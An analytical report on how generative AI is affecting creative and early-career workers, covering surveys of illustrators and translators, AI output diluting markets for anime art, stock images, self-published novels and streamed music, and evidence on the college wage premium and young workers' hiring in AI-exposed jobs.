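Surveys can reach freelancers who do not use a platform, and the Association of Illustrators, a British trade body, ran one in 2026. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* (2026) reported that AI was changing how many commissions clients offer and how they structure and value them. A Chinese newspaper's summary, 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), gives the main figures. Of 549 illustrators, 46 percent had lost work because a client chose AI, up from 32 percent in 2025. More than half had earned less from illustration over the past year, and 22 percent of those had lost more than half of this income. Among those who had lost work to AI and could estimate the cost, more than half put it at £2,500 or more over the year, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more.

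AI also brought illustrators some work, though not always the kind they want. Thirty-six percent said clients had asked them to copy, correct or redraw an AI picture. According to Corrêa de Brito's *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (2026), comics artists had such commissions too. The association warned against blaming AI for everything, because the economy was weak and clients had been squeezing creative budgets for years.

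The 46 percent is not a reliable estimate for all British illustrators. *AI and the Future of Illustration*, the Association of Illustrators' invitation to the survey, asked people to pass it on and said the answers would support campaigning and talks with the government. It encouraged unaffected illustrators to reply too, but those who had lost work had more reason to do so. The association had also helped to launch a report calling for urgent action on AI and creators' rights, according to Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*.

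The rise from 32 percent is more informative, if similar people answered both times. But the question seems to cover work lost at any time, so someone who lost a commission in 2024 could answer yes every year afterwards. The share could then keep rising even if new losses slowed.

A much larger Japanese survey found less harm. The Freelance League of Japan collected 24,991 responses online in October 2025, more than half of them from illustrators, according to Amber V's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"*. About 12 percent said that AI had reduced their income over the past year. According to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*, 9.3 percent had lost between 10 and 50 percent of their income, and 2.7 percent had lost more than half.

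If the typical losses in these two groups were 30 and 75 percent, AI had cost the respondents about 5 percent of their income on average. This rough estimate assumes everyone earned the same and leaves out smaller losses and any gains. The sample could also be skewed if people who feel threatened by AI were more likely to answer, and having 25,000 replies would not correct for that.

Few surveys include a question on whether AI has raised anyone's income. The newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association included one in their spring 2026 survey of about 300 illustrators, designers and other visual creators. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reported that 22 percent had lost income to AI in the past year, 9 percent had gained income and 49 percent had seen no change. The most common reason for a loss was that clients had replaced orders with AI, followed by competitors' use of AI.

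Lost commissions do not always mean a lower income. In early 2026, about 600 members of the UK's Association of Photographers answered a survey, and 58 percent said they had lost commissioned work to AI, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Yet respondents also reported that their income had risen by 10 percent in a year. Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* (2026) noted that the share was the same as in 2025, but the average loss had grown from £14,400 to £34,900 per person. The photographers may have found other work to replace what they lost. They may also have overestimated what clients would have paid without AI, and a few very high estimates could have raised the average considerably.

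None of these surveys has a control group, so they all depend on creators knowing why the work stopped. An illustrator who stops hearing from a client often can't tell whether the client chose AI, a cheaper illustrator or no picture.

### Translators

Software is closer to fully replacing human workers in translation than in any of these other trades. Free software has offered rough translations for about twenty years, and current models often produce drafts that need few corrections.

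The Bookseller's *A third of translators report losing work to generative AI systems* describes a survey of 787 members of the Society of Authors in January 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT appeared. A third of the translators and a quarter of the illustrators said they had already lost work to AI. Translators were also the most likely to use AI, at 37 percent. The society mainly represents people who write and translate books, so its members were probably safer than translators of manuals and product descriptions. The 20 to 50 percent fall in platform demand for skills such as writing and translation is stronger evidence, because it is based on what clients did rather than what translators remember.

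Neither figure shows how many people still make a living from translation. Payroll records are little help because so many translators are freelancers, and household surveys still count a translator as working if their orders have halved.

Pay rates are hard to interpret too, because the work has changed. Agencies often send translators a machine draft to correct and pay less per word than for a translation from scratch. Suppose a translator used to translate 2,500 words a day at 10 cents a word, and now corrects 6,000 words a day at 4 cents. The rate per word has fallen 60 percent, but a full day's pay has fallen only from $250 to $240. An income survey of fully booked translators would show almost no change. But the same amount of text now takes less than half as many days, so some translators will have too little work unless clients order 2.4 times as much.

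Lower prices encourage companies to translate text they would once have left in one language, but they may use only machine translation for much of it. Human translators are likely to keep work longest where a mistake is expensive, as in a contract, or where readers care about style, as in a novel.

### The loss in each trade

| Trade | Loss so far | Is AI the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Platform demand for writing and translation down 20–50%; total loss of income unknown | Almost certainly the main cause |
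| Commercial writing and editing | Earnings down about 5% on Upwork within eight months; larger falls in demand later | Very likely the main cause on platforms |
| Illustration | Platform posts for images down 17%; perhaps 5% of income in Japan by late 2025 | Very likely an important cause |
| Photography | Many lost commissions in the UK, but rising incomes | Likely for some commissions |
| Film and television | Nearly a third of US jobs | Probably a small part so far |
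| Newspapers, magazines and books | More than 70,000 US jobs | Unclear, since the decline is decades old |
| Live performance | In-person entertainment in the US is growing | No sign of a loss to AI |

The evidence on AI's effects is strongest for freelance work, partly because the effects are easiest to measure there. Platforms record each contract, and clients could replace a freelancer as soon as a new model came out. A film takes years to plan and make, so AI's effects on film employment could come later and more gradually, which would make them harder to separate from other changes in the industry.

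Some novelists have already lost the second jobs that support their writing. In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 39 percent of British novelists said that AI had already reduced their income, partly through the loss of such work. In platform data, a novelist's lost copywriting job counts only as a loss in copywriting, even if it was paying for the next novel.

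## Does a flood of AI output starve the people who carry on?

Market dilution, the loss of attention and money to a flood of AI output, can affect even creators who never use AI. It happens when AI multiplies the number of works available but people have no more time to read, look or listen.

Suppose artists post 1,000 new pictures a day on a website, and visitors save each one ten times on average. AI users then add 250 pictures a day that visitors like just as much. If the total number of saves stays the same, the average falls from ten saves per picture to eight, although nobody prefers the AI pictures. The loss is smaller if visitors ignore the AI pictures or if those pictures bring in new visitors, and larger if AI pictures crowd the search results and visitors stop looking.

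### Anime pictures

Pixiv, a Japanese website with more than 100 million registered users, is the world's largest for anime and manga-style pictures. Anyone can view them for free. Artists post there to attract followers, some of whom then pay a monthly subscription for extra pictures or commission new ones. On 3 October 2022 the American company Anlatan launched the NovelAI image generator, which was unusually good at this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November AI had produced about 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics, because the generator could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next.

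Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, used this difference to measure the effect on existing artists. They compared about 675,000 illustrators with about 60,000 comic artists, all of whom had posted before the launch, and followed them until March 2023. Fewer than 0.5 percent switched to posting mainly AI pictures, so the results almost entirely reflect people who carried on without AI, or at least used it only behind the scenes.

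After the launch, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists'. Each illustration also received 28.5 to 32.4 percent fewer new bookmarks, which visitors use to save pictures they like. If AI made 22 percent of the pictures and the same number of bookmarks were spread evenly across all of them, human pictures would lose only about 22 percent of their bookmarks. Some visitors may have moved from illustrations to comics, which would widen the gap. Bookmarks for illustrations and comics had also begun to diverge in the two months before the launch, which Kim and colleagues attribute to an unusually large comics fair that August.

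Comparing franchises gives better evidence that AI pictures caused the loss. Much of Pixiv is fan art, and AI users posted far more pictures of some franchises than of others. For every ten AI pictures added per hundred that people used to post, bookmarks per illustration fell by roughly a further 11 percent. Uploads fell by only about a further 1 percent, which could be chance (p = 0.075). So AI pictures clearly took attention, but some illustrators may have posted less for other reasons. Kim and colleagues cite research in which photographers uploaded less after companies used their pictures to train AI.

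The effect on income is harder to judge. Uploads fell by 14.3 percent among illustrators who mostly linked their posts to paid work and by 9.4 percent among the rest. But the 14.3 percent is relative to comic artists who also sold their work, and those artists posted about 12 percent more after the launch than other comic artists did. Part of the gap may therefore reflect more posting by commercial comic artists rather than a steeper decline among commercial illustrators. Only 2.3 percent of the illustrators were commercial in this sense, so most of the decline was in work done for little or no money. Those illustrators may have kept drawing without posting the results.

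Uploads fell most among the most active illustrators, by about 15 percent for the top 1 percent, but rose by 7 percent among the less active half, perhaps because AI helped beginners with sketches. Illustrators in the most crowded areas also tried to avoid competing with AI users. They used fewer of the tags that AI users favoured, such as those for common character types, and drew characters from more franchises. But the newcomers were hard to avoid because an illustrator who joined after the launch and mainly used AI uploaded about 15 pictures a month, roughly ten times as many as an established illustrator.

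### Stock images

Sales figures are available for stock images, which newspapers and businesses buy to illustrate articles and advertisements. In December 2022, a large stock-image website began letting artists sell AI images if they labelled them. Because of legal concerns, it kept AI images out of some markets, such as those for pictures containing brand names. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam compared these markets with those open to AI. Their newest estimates are in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026).

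Total sales rose by 82 percent, but sales of images made without AI fell by 28 percent. For every 100 images the website used to sell, it now sells 182, of which 110 are made with AI and 72 without. About a quarter of the AI sales therefore replaced human ones, and the rest were new business. The website charges the same for every image and pays the artist 33 percent of the net price (Goldberg and Lam, 2025, *Generative AI in Equilibrium*). So artists' combined income from images made without AI probably fell by about 28 percent too. Buyers could see the AI labels, which suggests that many did not mind using an AI picture.

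The number of artists working without AI fell by 29 percent, and their total sales fell by about the same percentage, so the average artist who remained may have sold as many images as before. But the quality of the remaining work rose by 2 percent, which Goldberg takes as a sign that weaker artists left. If those artists had sold less than the average, the ones who stayed must have lost sales. Some of the artists no longer working without AI may have switched to it instead of giving up.

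Artists who carried on without AI moved towards more specialised subjects, but this may not protect them for long. In the 2025 version of the study, AI production grew most in small markets and took over some niche ones almost completely. Pictures of people were safer, because to sell one an artist needs a signed release from the person in it, which is difficult to get for an AI-generated face.

### Books

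Amazon's e-book shop has grown even faster. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) estimates that new English-language e-books there rose from about 100,000 a month before mid-2022 to more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. The number of new travel books rose ninefold. Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of about 48,000 books through the AI detector Pangram. The share with AI text was close to zero until the end of 2022, then rose to 30 percent during 2023, 45 percent during 2024 and more than 60 percent during 2025. These shares are about what we would expect if AI accounted for all the growth in releases, so a large error by the detector is unlikely.

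Most of these books have few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel used a book's number of ratings to estimate its readership, and found that books with AI text got 61 percent fewer ratings than other books in the same category and month. Their star ratings were also lower. Much of the difference comes from who uses AI, since new authors and those with few readers were more likely to adopt it. Among books by the same author, the gap was only 35 to 40 percent as large.

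In the latest version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, authors who were active before the AI boom released more books than before, and their output without AI stayed stable. Books without AI also kept getting about as many ratings each. This is good evidence that AI had not driven many established authors to quit by the end of 2025. It is weaker evidence about income, because someone can publish more books and earn less from each. Some authors may be publishing more because each book earns them less.

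The benefit to readers also looks smaller than it did at first. In January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise consumer surplus from books, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by a quarter to a half. In May they used the detector to compare the actual market with one without AI books, and estimated the gain at 0.4 percent for 2023, 3.3 percent for 2024 and 7.2 percent for 2025. The latest version describes the gain only as modest. Readers gained little from three times as many books partly because AI did not improve the best ones. The 200 most-read new books in each category and month had no more readers than in the past, and the improvement came among lower-ranked books.

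### Self-published novels

Self-published writers of romance, crime and fantasy seem to have fared worse. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained the full text of 14,419 such novels, published on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, and matched them to daily sales records from a major publisher. None of the books disclosed whether AI had helped to write them. Pangram flagged more than a quarter of the text as AI-generated in 20 percent of the books, the paper's threshold for substantial AI text. It flagged nothing in 63 percent.

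The books with substantial AI text accounted for 12.1 percent of all sales over their first three months on sale, which was less than their share of titles. But their share of quarterly sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent by mid-2026. By the end of the period, they also made up 31 percent of the books newly entering the top 25 in their genres.

The study's most dramatic figures exaggerate the dilution. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of books in the sample selling each quarter grew 19.2-fold, but quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half. However, the sample contains no books from before 2023, so the first quarter includes only new releases, while later quarters also include titles that are two or three years old. Because most novels sell best when they first appear, revenue per book would have fallen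 even if nobody had used AI.

A fairer comparison counts only each book's earnings from advance orders and its first three months on sale. By this measure, books without AI text published in 2025 earned less on average than those published in 2023 in seven of eight genres. These figures exclude books with AI text, so the fall wasn't caused by poorly selling AI books pulling down the average. It probably wasn't caused by the best human authors switching to AI either, because Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were more likely to switch.

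The exception was fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and least, and where revenue per book without AI text rose by 35 percent. Chakrabarty and colleagues see this as evidence against a general slump. It supports their view, but fantasy could also have had a few good years for other reasons, and eight genres are too few to rule that out. Moreover, revenue per book rose in 2024, when AI books were already multiplying, before falling in 2025. The study therefore makes dilution likely but doesn't prove that AI caused the whole decline.

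The losses may be larger where readers pay by subscription. Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, lets customers borrow as many books as they like for a monthly fee. In genres where more of the novels are in the service, the lead of books without AI text over AI books was smaller by about 8.5 percentage points of sales. A reader who has already paid the fee risks only time by trying an unknown author, so people can end up reading a mediocre AI novel they would not have bought.

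These results and those of Reimers and Waldfogel can both be true. Reimers and Waldfogel's figures measure ratings rather than revenue, and they cover every kind of e-book, including those from traditional publishers, whose authors often have loyal readers and publicity budgets. A self-published romance novelist depends much more on Amazon's rankings and competes with people who can publish far more often. Krass describes in *AI-Assisted Writing* an author who used chatbots to publish 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in a year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies. That averages about 250 copies per book, which is a good return on a couple of days' work, though it would be a poor one on a year's writing.

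All these figures depend on how accurate the detector is. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of readers' suspicions, warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text. The figures also miss books whose authors used a chatbot only for the plot, so AI may have contributed to more books than the figures indicate.

### Songs and the royalty pool

Most music streaming services pay for all listening out of one pool of money, which comes from subscriptions and advertising. They divide it roughly in proportion to streams, so:

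income from human music = pool × human streams ÷ all streams

Suppose the pool is €1 million a month and people stream songs 100 million times, all of them made by humans. Each stream pays one cent, so a band with a million streams earns €10,000. AI can reduce the band's income in two ways.

If AI songs add 5 million streams, the same €1 million has to cover 105 million streams. The rate falls by 4.8 percent to about 0.95 cents, and every musician's earnings fall by the same percentage. The band earns €9,524, although its fans listen as much as ever.

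If AI songs instead replace 5 million plays of human songs, the total stays at 100 million plays and the rate stays at one cent. Human musicians as a group lose 5 percent of their income. The loss is uneven, because AI would probably replace music for studying or sleeping before it replaced a favourite band. Someone who makes piano music for relaxation could lose half their income while a pop star loses nothing.

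AI now produces about half of the new music that reaches some services. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reported in October that the French service Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than 50 percent of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams, and up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. AppleInsider's *AI songs are flooding Apple Music but nobody is actually listening* reported in April that AI made more than a third of the tracks Apple Music received but under 0.5 percent of what people played.

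Fraudsters use software to play songs and collect the royalties. AI lets them upload thousands of songs and have the software play each one only a few times, which attracts less notice than millions of plays of a single song. Deezer excludes the fake streams it detects from royalty payments. Apple excluded about 2 billion fake streams in 2025 and returned the royalties to the pool, according to 9to5Mac.

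Deezer's figures suggest that the damage to human musicians is small. If AI accounts for 3 percent of streams and the company excludes 85 percent of those from the royalty pool, the rest take less than 0.5 percent of it. A musician who earns €20,000 a year from the service would lose about €90, or about €600 if Deezer caught none of the fraud. Fraud also existed before AI music. Chaoszine put the fraudulent share of all Deezer streams at 8 percent, so fully AI-generated songs can account for at most about a third of fraudulent streams.

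These sums are far below some forecasts. Deezer cites a study by the consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, which represents royalty collection societies around the world. The study found that AI could put nearly 25 percent of creators' revenue at risk by 2028. That forecast could come true only if people listened to far more AI music or if AI took away other income, such as fees for music in films and advertisements.

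### Is the flood mostly unread and unheard?

How much human creators have to fear from AI depends on the market. This evidence can be read hopefully, since they have little to fear where AI adds a great deal of work that hardly anyone wants. The table's shares for stock images follow from Goldberg's estimates for the markets that allow AI.

| Market | AI share of works | AI share of sales or listening |
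|---|---|---|
| Stock images | About 64% of new images | About 60% |
| Self-published genre novels | 20% of titles published 2023–26 | About 20% by mid-2026 |
| Deezer | About half of new tracks | 1–3%, mostly fraudulent |
| Apple Music | More than a third of new tracks | Under 0.5% |

The hopeful reading is wrong for stock images, where buyers choose AI pictures almost in proportion to how many are on offer. It was right about genre novels in 2023 but is becoming less so. Reimers and Waldfogel found a similar trend across a wider range of books. In the eight narrower categories where they followed authors' careers, AI books released in 2023 received 89 percent fewer ratings than other books, and those released in 2025 received 78 percent fewer. The gap also narrowed over time when they compared books by the same author. Authors' practice with AI did not seem to explain this, so the most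 likely reason is that the models had improved.

So far, the hopeful reading fits music best. Deezer received about 10,000 AI tracks a day in January 2025, 60,000 a year later and nearly 90,000 by October 2026. iMusician, a music distributor, put AI music at 1 to 3 percent of streams in early 2026, and Deezer gave the same range in October, so the reported share has not risen with uploads. But the range is wide enough to hide a large change, because the share could have tripled from 1 to 3 percent without leaving it.

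People also hear more AI music than they realise. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reported that 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In a separate survey of eight countries, 74 percent of streaming users thought they had none. One track in a playlist of several hundred makes little difference to anyone's royalties, but its presence suggests that listeners do not reject AI music when they come across it. In an earlier Deezer survey, 97 percent of people could not reliably tell AI music from human music.

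Low listening figures for AI songs therefore reflect how streaming services treat them as well as what people like. Deezer leaves the AI songs it detects out of its recommendations and editors' playlists, and plans to let users remove them from search results too. Houghton (2026) reports in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* that Spotify has taken 50 million AI tracks out of its recommendations. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to it but does not tell customers, so AI novels compete unlabelled in the same rankings as human ones. If streaming services treated AI songs the same way, people would probably listen to more of them.

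Some services have more reason than others to limit AI work. A streaming service that pays out a fixed share of its revenue earns nothing extra when a subscriber plays an AI song instead of a human one, and AI songs may annoy listeners and record companies. But a shop that takes a cut of each sale gains whenever AI work brings in more buyers. The stock-image website sold 82 percent more images after it allowed AI images, so it has little commercial reason to exclude them to protect the artists who lost sales.

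## Do a degree and a first job still pay off?

Students borrow for a degree, and beginners accept low pay in a first job, because they expect to earn more later. American graduates still earn far more than people who stopped at high school, but the gap has narrowed since 2022. First jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI have also become harder to get.

### How far has the college wage premium fallen?

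The economists José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín estimate that US college graduates earned about 87 percent more than non-graduates in 2022 and about 78 percent more in 2026, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era*. These percentages are converted from the abstract's figures of 0.626 and 0.575, which are differences between the natural logarithms of wages. If a non-graduate earned $40,000 in both years, a graduate's pay would have fallen from about $74,800 to $71,100.

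To estimate AI's part in this, they compared wage growth in occupations with different exposure scores. By 2026, going from no exposure to full exposure was associated with wages that were lower by 0.086, again in logarithms. Graduates tend to work in more exposed occupations, so their average pay suffered more:

AI's contribution = 0.086 × (graduates' average exposure − non-graduates' average exposure)

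They estimate that exposure to AI accounts for 28 percent of the fall, or about 0.014 out of 0.051. That implies a difference in average exposure of about 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the effect of AI exposure, the premium in 2026 would have been about 80 percent instead of 78, so this effect makes up two or three of the nine points lost.

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín call this pattern noncausal. The calculation attributes to AI anything else that slowed pay in exposed occupations after 2022, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic hiring boom in white-collar work. It could also miss some of AI's effects. For example, if graduates who can't find exposed jobs crowd into other occupations and lower pay there, the gap between the two kinds of occupation would understate the damage.

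Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted the abstract on his blog, wrote that he does not see AI as driving these changes. He gave no reasons, but according to the abstract's figures, 72 percent of the fall has other causes.

### A slowdown that began before ChatGPT

The college wage premium stopped growing long before generative AI. According to the Cleveland Fed (2025), a typical graduate earned about 60 percent more than a comparable non-graduate in the late 1960s, more than 100 percent more around 2000, and 90 percent more recently. *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium* (Bengali, Valletta and Zhao, 2025) examines this change with data from 1961 to 2023. In *What happened to the college wage premium?*, Camner McKay (2025) attributes the stagnation to slower growth in demand for graduates relative to workers who finished only high school. She also reports Bengali's view that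 the pattern predates AI and that AI is not specifically responsible for it.

One possible reason for the slower demand is that fewer new technologies were arriving. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo develop this idea in a model, first published as *New Technologies and the College Premium* (2025) and later as *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (2026). In the model, graduates learn to use new technologies faster than other people, so employers pay them a premium. Their advantage fades as each technology becomes standard and easier to use. The premium therefore rises when new technologies arrive quickly and falls when they arrive slowly.

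Job advertisements fit the first part of this account. According to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*, the newest technologies have about as many openings for graduates as for non-graduates, while technologies 70 or 80 years old have about one opening for graduates for every five for non-graduates. Hassan and colleagues found that the creation of new technologies sped up from the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s. In their model, the faster pace raises the skill premium by 32 percent, and the rise begins to reverse in the 2010s.

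If they are right, part of the recent fall would have happened without AI. In their model, a new technology increases demand for graduates for a while, so AI should too. But AI may not, because a chatbot takes instructions in ordinary language, and graduates may have little advantage in learning to use it.

But a slow reversal does not easily explain how fast the premium has fallen since 2022. Graduates' lead shrank by more than ten points in over two decades on the Cleveland Fed's measure, and by nine points in four years on Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín's. The measures differ, but the contrast suggests something new happened after 2022, even if it was only that non-graduates' pay grew unusually fast. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín also calculate that demand for graduates, relative to other workers, has fallen for a sustained period for the first time in a series that begins in 1914. They infer demand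 from the premium and the number of graduates, so the calculation can't show why demand fell.

### Does experience now matter more than schooling?

AI may be changing which kind of knowledge employers pay for. In *Practice Makes Perfect*, Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026) compared American wages in the most and least exposed quarters of occupations from 2018 to June 2026. Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling added about 7.5 percent to pay in the most exposed occupations. Afterwards, that gain fell by about half a percentage point relative to the change in the least exposed occupations. Someone with four more years of schooling than a colleague in the same exposed occupation would have earned about 35 percent more before ChatGPT and about 32 percent more after it.

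The reward for another year of experience rose by about a quarter of a percentage point for people three years into their careers, showed no clear change at fifteen years, and fell by about 0.12 points at twenty-five years.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain this by separating knowledge that people can write down from judgement that they gain through practice. Schools mostly teach the first kind, which AI now makes easy to get. This makes practical judgement more valuable, and people acquire it fastest early in their careers. Much of what older workers know, however, concerns methods that AI is replacing.

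These estimates compare people within the same occupation, so they leave out one of the main benefits of a degree, access to better-paid occupations. The schooling effect appeared in the first year after ChatGPT's release, which is consistent with AI being the cause but surprisingly fast, since employers usually adjust pay slowly. A larger reward for early experience doesn't necessarily help beginners, because it can also result from starting pay falling while pay after five years stays the same.

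Experience matters to graduates in particular because a degree pays off slowly. Harvard economist David Deming used a survey that follows the same Americans for decades and found that the earnings premium from a degree grows substantially over a career, according to The Bulwark's *Yes, College Is Still a Good Investment*. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite his estimates of 27 percent at age 25 and 60 percent at age 55. For someone who would otherwise earn $40,000 at both ages, the degree adds $10,800 a year at 25 and $24,000 at 55.

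A simple comparison of young workers' earnings gives a much higher figure than Deming's 27 percent. According to Michigan Future's *Recent college graduates are doing just fine* (2026), people aged 25 to 34 with at least a bachelor's degree had median earnings of $70,770 in 2024, 76 percent more than the $40,270 for those with only a high school diploma. But the graduates include people with postgraduate degrees, and some would have earned more than average even without going to college.

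Deming's result supports going to college if careers continue to develop as they did for people now in their fifties. A student who graduates in 2027 will reach that age around 2060, so the years when the degree adds most to earnings are also the hardest to predict. That earnings premium can grow only if the graduate gets a first job that builds experience.

### Fewer first jobs

The most detailed evidence on first jobs comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records on between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month and sorts their occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the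 exposed groups was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employers reduced the number of young workers in jobs exposed to AI mainly by hiring fewer of them. Young people already in those jobs did not leave or lose them more often than others. When American cities switched to automatic telephone exchanges, older operators suffered most, while young women entering the labour market mostly found other work. This time, older workers have largely kept their jobs. Growth in less exposed occupations has made up for most of the decline in young people's employment, but their total employment in the sample still fell by about 2 percent, while it grew in every older age group.

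How people use AI also seems to matter for employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI from those where they mostly work with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percent more where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher. Occupations where people mainly used AI as a helper showed no such fall, and employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster in those occupations.

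### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts and do not claim to measure AI's effect. Other economists have suggested several alternative explanations, and education is the hardest to rule out. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, and students who went through school or college during the pandemic may have learnt less. In the version of the comparison that starts in 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference was 9 points. But that adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect, because AI is good at what graduates learn on their courses, so the two figures are best read as a range.

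The decline may also have started too early for ChatGPT to be its original cause, as Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points early in the pandemic and has since fallen by about 30. A return to normal would account for the first 13 points of the fall, which had happened by late 2022. The other 17 came after ChatGPT's release and took relative employment well below its pre-pandemic level, so the earlier trend explains only part of the decline.

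Remote work is another possible explanation, because new employees may be harder to train from a distance. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that adjusting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and hiring in data from online profiles and job advertisements. In the ADP data, the same adjustment only reduces the gap from 18 points to 15, and adjusting for interest rates barely changes it.

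A bigger problem is that ADP's customers may not represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell 13 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP data, but only about 2 points in a large government survey, which could be chance. The two sources agree for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree mainly about education, health and public administration. The 19 percent shortfall is therefore a reasonable guide to offices and software companies, but probably too high for young Americans in general.

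A smaller national survey also shows a decline. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated with data to mid-2026, Dominski and Lee used exposure scores that rise as AI improves. Where exposure rose one standard deviation more after early 2023, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent. Remote work did not explain the fall, but part of it reflects the comparison group, because young people's employment held up well in health care and other in-person services.

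Unemployment figures seem to contradict this. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank, concludes in *Class of 2026* that AI is unlikely to be driving the weak job market, because unemployment has risen among young people both with and without degrees, even though graduates are far more likely to work in exposed occupations. But many people without degrees also do exposed work, for example as receptionists and office clerks, and Dominski and Lee found a slightly larger decline among young workers without a degree, at about 10 percent. A general slump in hiring would raise unemployment in both groups, and AI could add to such a slump.

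A weaker but common argument for AI's influence is that recent graduates now have a higher unemployment rate than American workers overall. According to InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, the timing of this change does not fit AI as the cause, and the change probably has more to do with a long-term shift in how many young non-graduates are in the labour force.

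AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in office jobs exposed to it, since the decline kept growing for more than three years after the pandemic boom had unwound and is steepest where people hand whole tasks to AI. AI's share of the decline is uncertain, but a share of half would be consistent with the adjustment for education.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs?

Employers who need fewer beginners can also offer them less money. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) looked for this in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, a separate study from their work on the college premium. They compared occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with those at the 10th, in industries such as finance, information and professional services, allowing for differences in remote work.

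In official data for 2025, median hourly pay in occupations more exposed to AI was 4.9 percent lower than if it had kept pace with pay in the others. By 2026, advertised pay was 8.7 percent lower by the same comparison. Estimated starting pay was 10.8 percent lower, though the company that supplied this figure calculates it partly from other sources. When estimated separately by seniority, starting pay was about 7.5 percent lower for junior positions and 3.2 percent lower for middle ones, but not clearly lower for senior ones.

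Pay in junior positions fell for people of all ages, including those over 40. The drop therefore affects career changers as well as new graduates. For example, an illustrator who retrains for office work at 45 also starts in a junior position.

Azar and colleagues found no clear change in total employment. This is compatible with the ADP data, in which 22- to 25-year-olds are less than a tenth of all workers and total employment in exposed jobs has also held up. But the two studies' findings on pay differ. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no obvious link between exposure and young workers' starting salaries. Their figures leave out bonuses and come mostly from larger employers, while the advertisements include positions that a company may never fill. Lower pay and a smaller chance of getting a job both reduce what a student can expect to earn from a course, though.

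Workers in exposed occupations have also become less likely to change employers. Moves from one job straight to another fell by 2.8 percentage points a year, more than a quarter of their earlier level. A better offer from another company is a common way to get a pay rise early in a career, so fewer moves could reduce graduates' earnings for years after their first job.

### How beginners pay for their training

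A first job usually provides training as well as a wage, and beginners fund much of that training through their work. The economist Gary Becker explained that employers are reluctant to pay for general skills because a trained worker can take them to a competitor. *The AI Becker problem*, by Luis Garicano in Silicon Continent, describes how law firms get round this. They bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts, which covers the lawyer's salary and makes the training worth providing. The lawyer accepts a salary below what the work brings in because the job also teaches them the trade.

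If AI reviews contracts in place of junior lawyers, a law firm loses its reason to train them, even if it still needs experienced lawyers. In a made-up example from another field, an illustration studio pays a junior artist $40,000 a year and spends another $20,000 a year of senior artists' time on teaching.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and teaching | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 |
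| Value of the junior's work before AI | $45,000 | $65,000 | $85,000 | $195,000 |
| Value once AI does the simple part | $20,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |

Before AI, the studio loses money in the first year but is $15,000 ahead after three. Once AI does the backgrounds and colouring, the studio loses $60,000. A fully trained illustrator may still be worth $100,000 a year, but the studio can't count on keeping one, because another studio could offer more. To break even, the studio would have to cut the junior's pay to $20,000, and few people could live on that.

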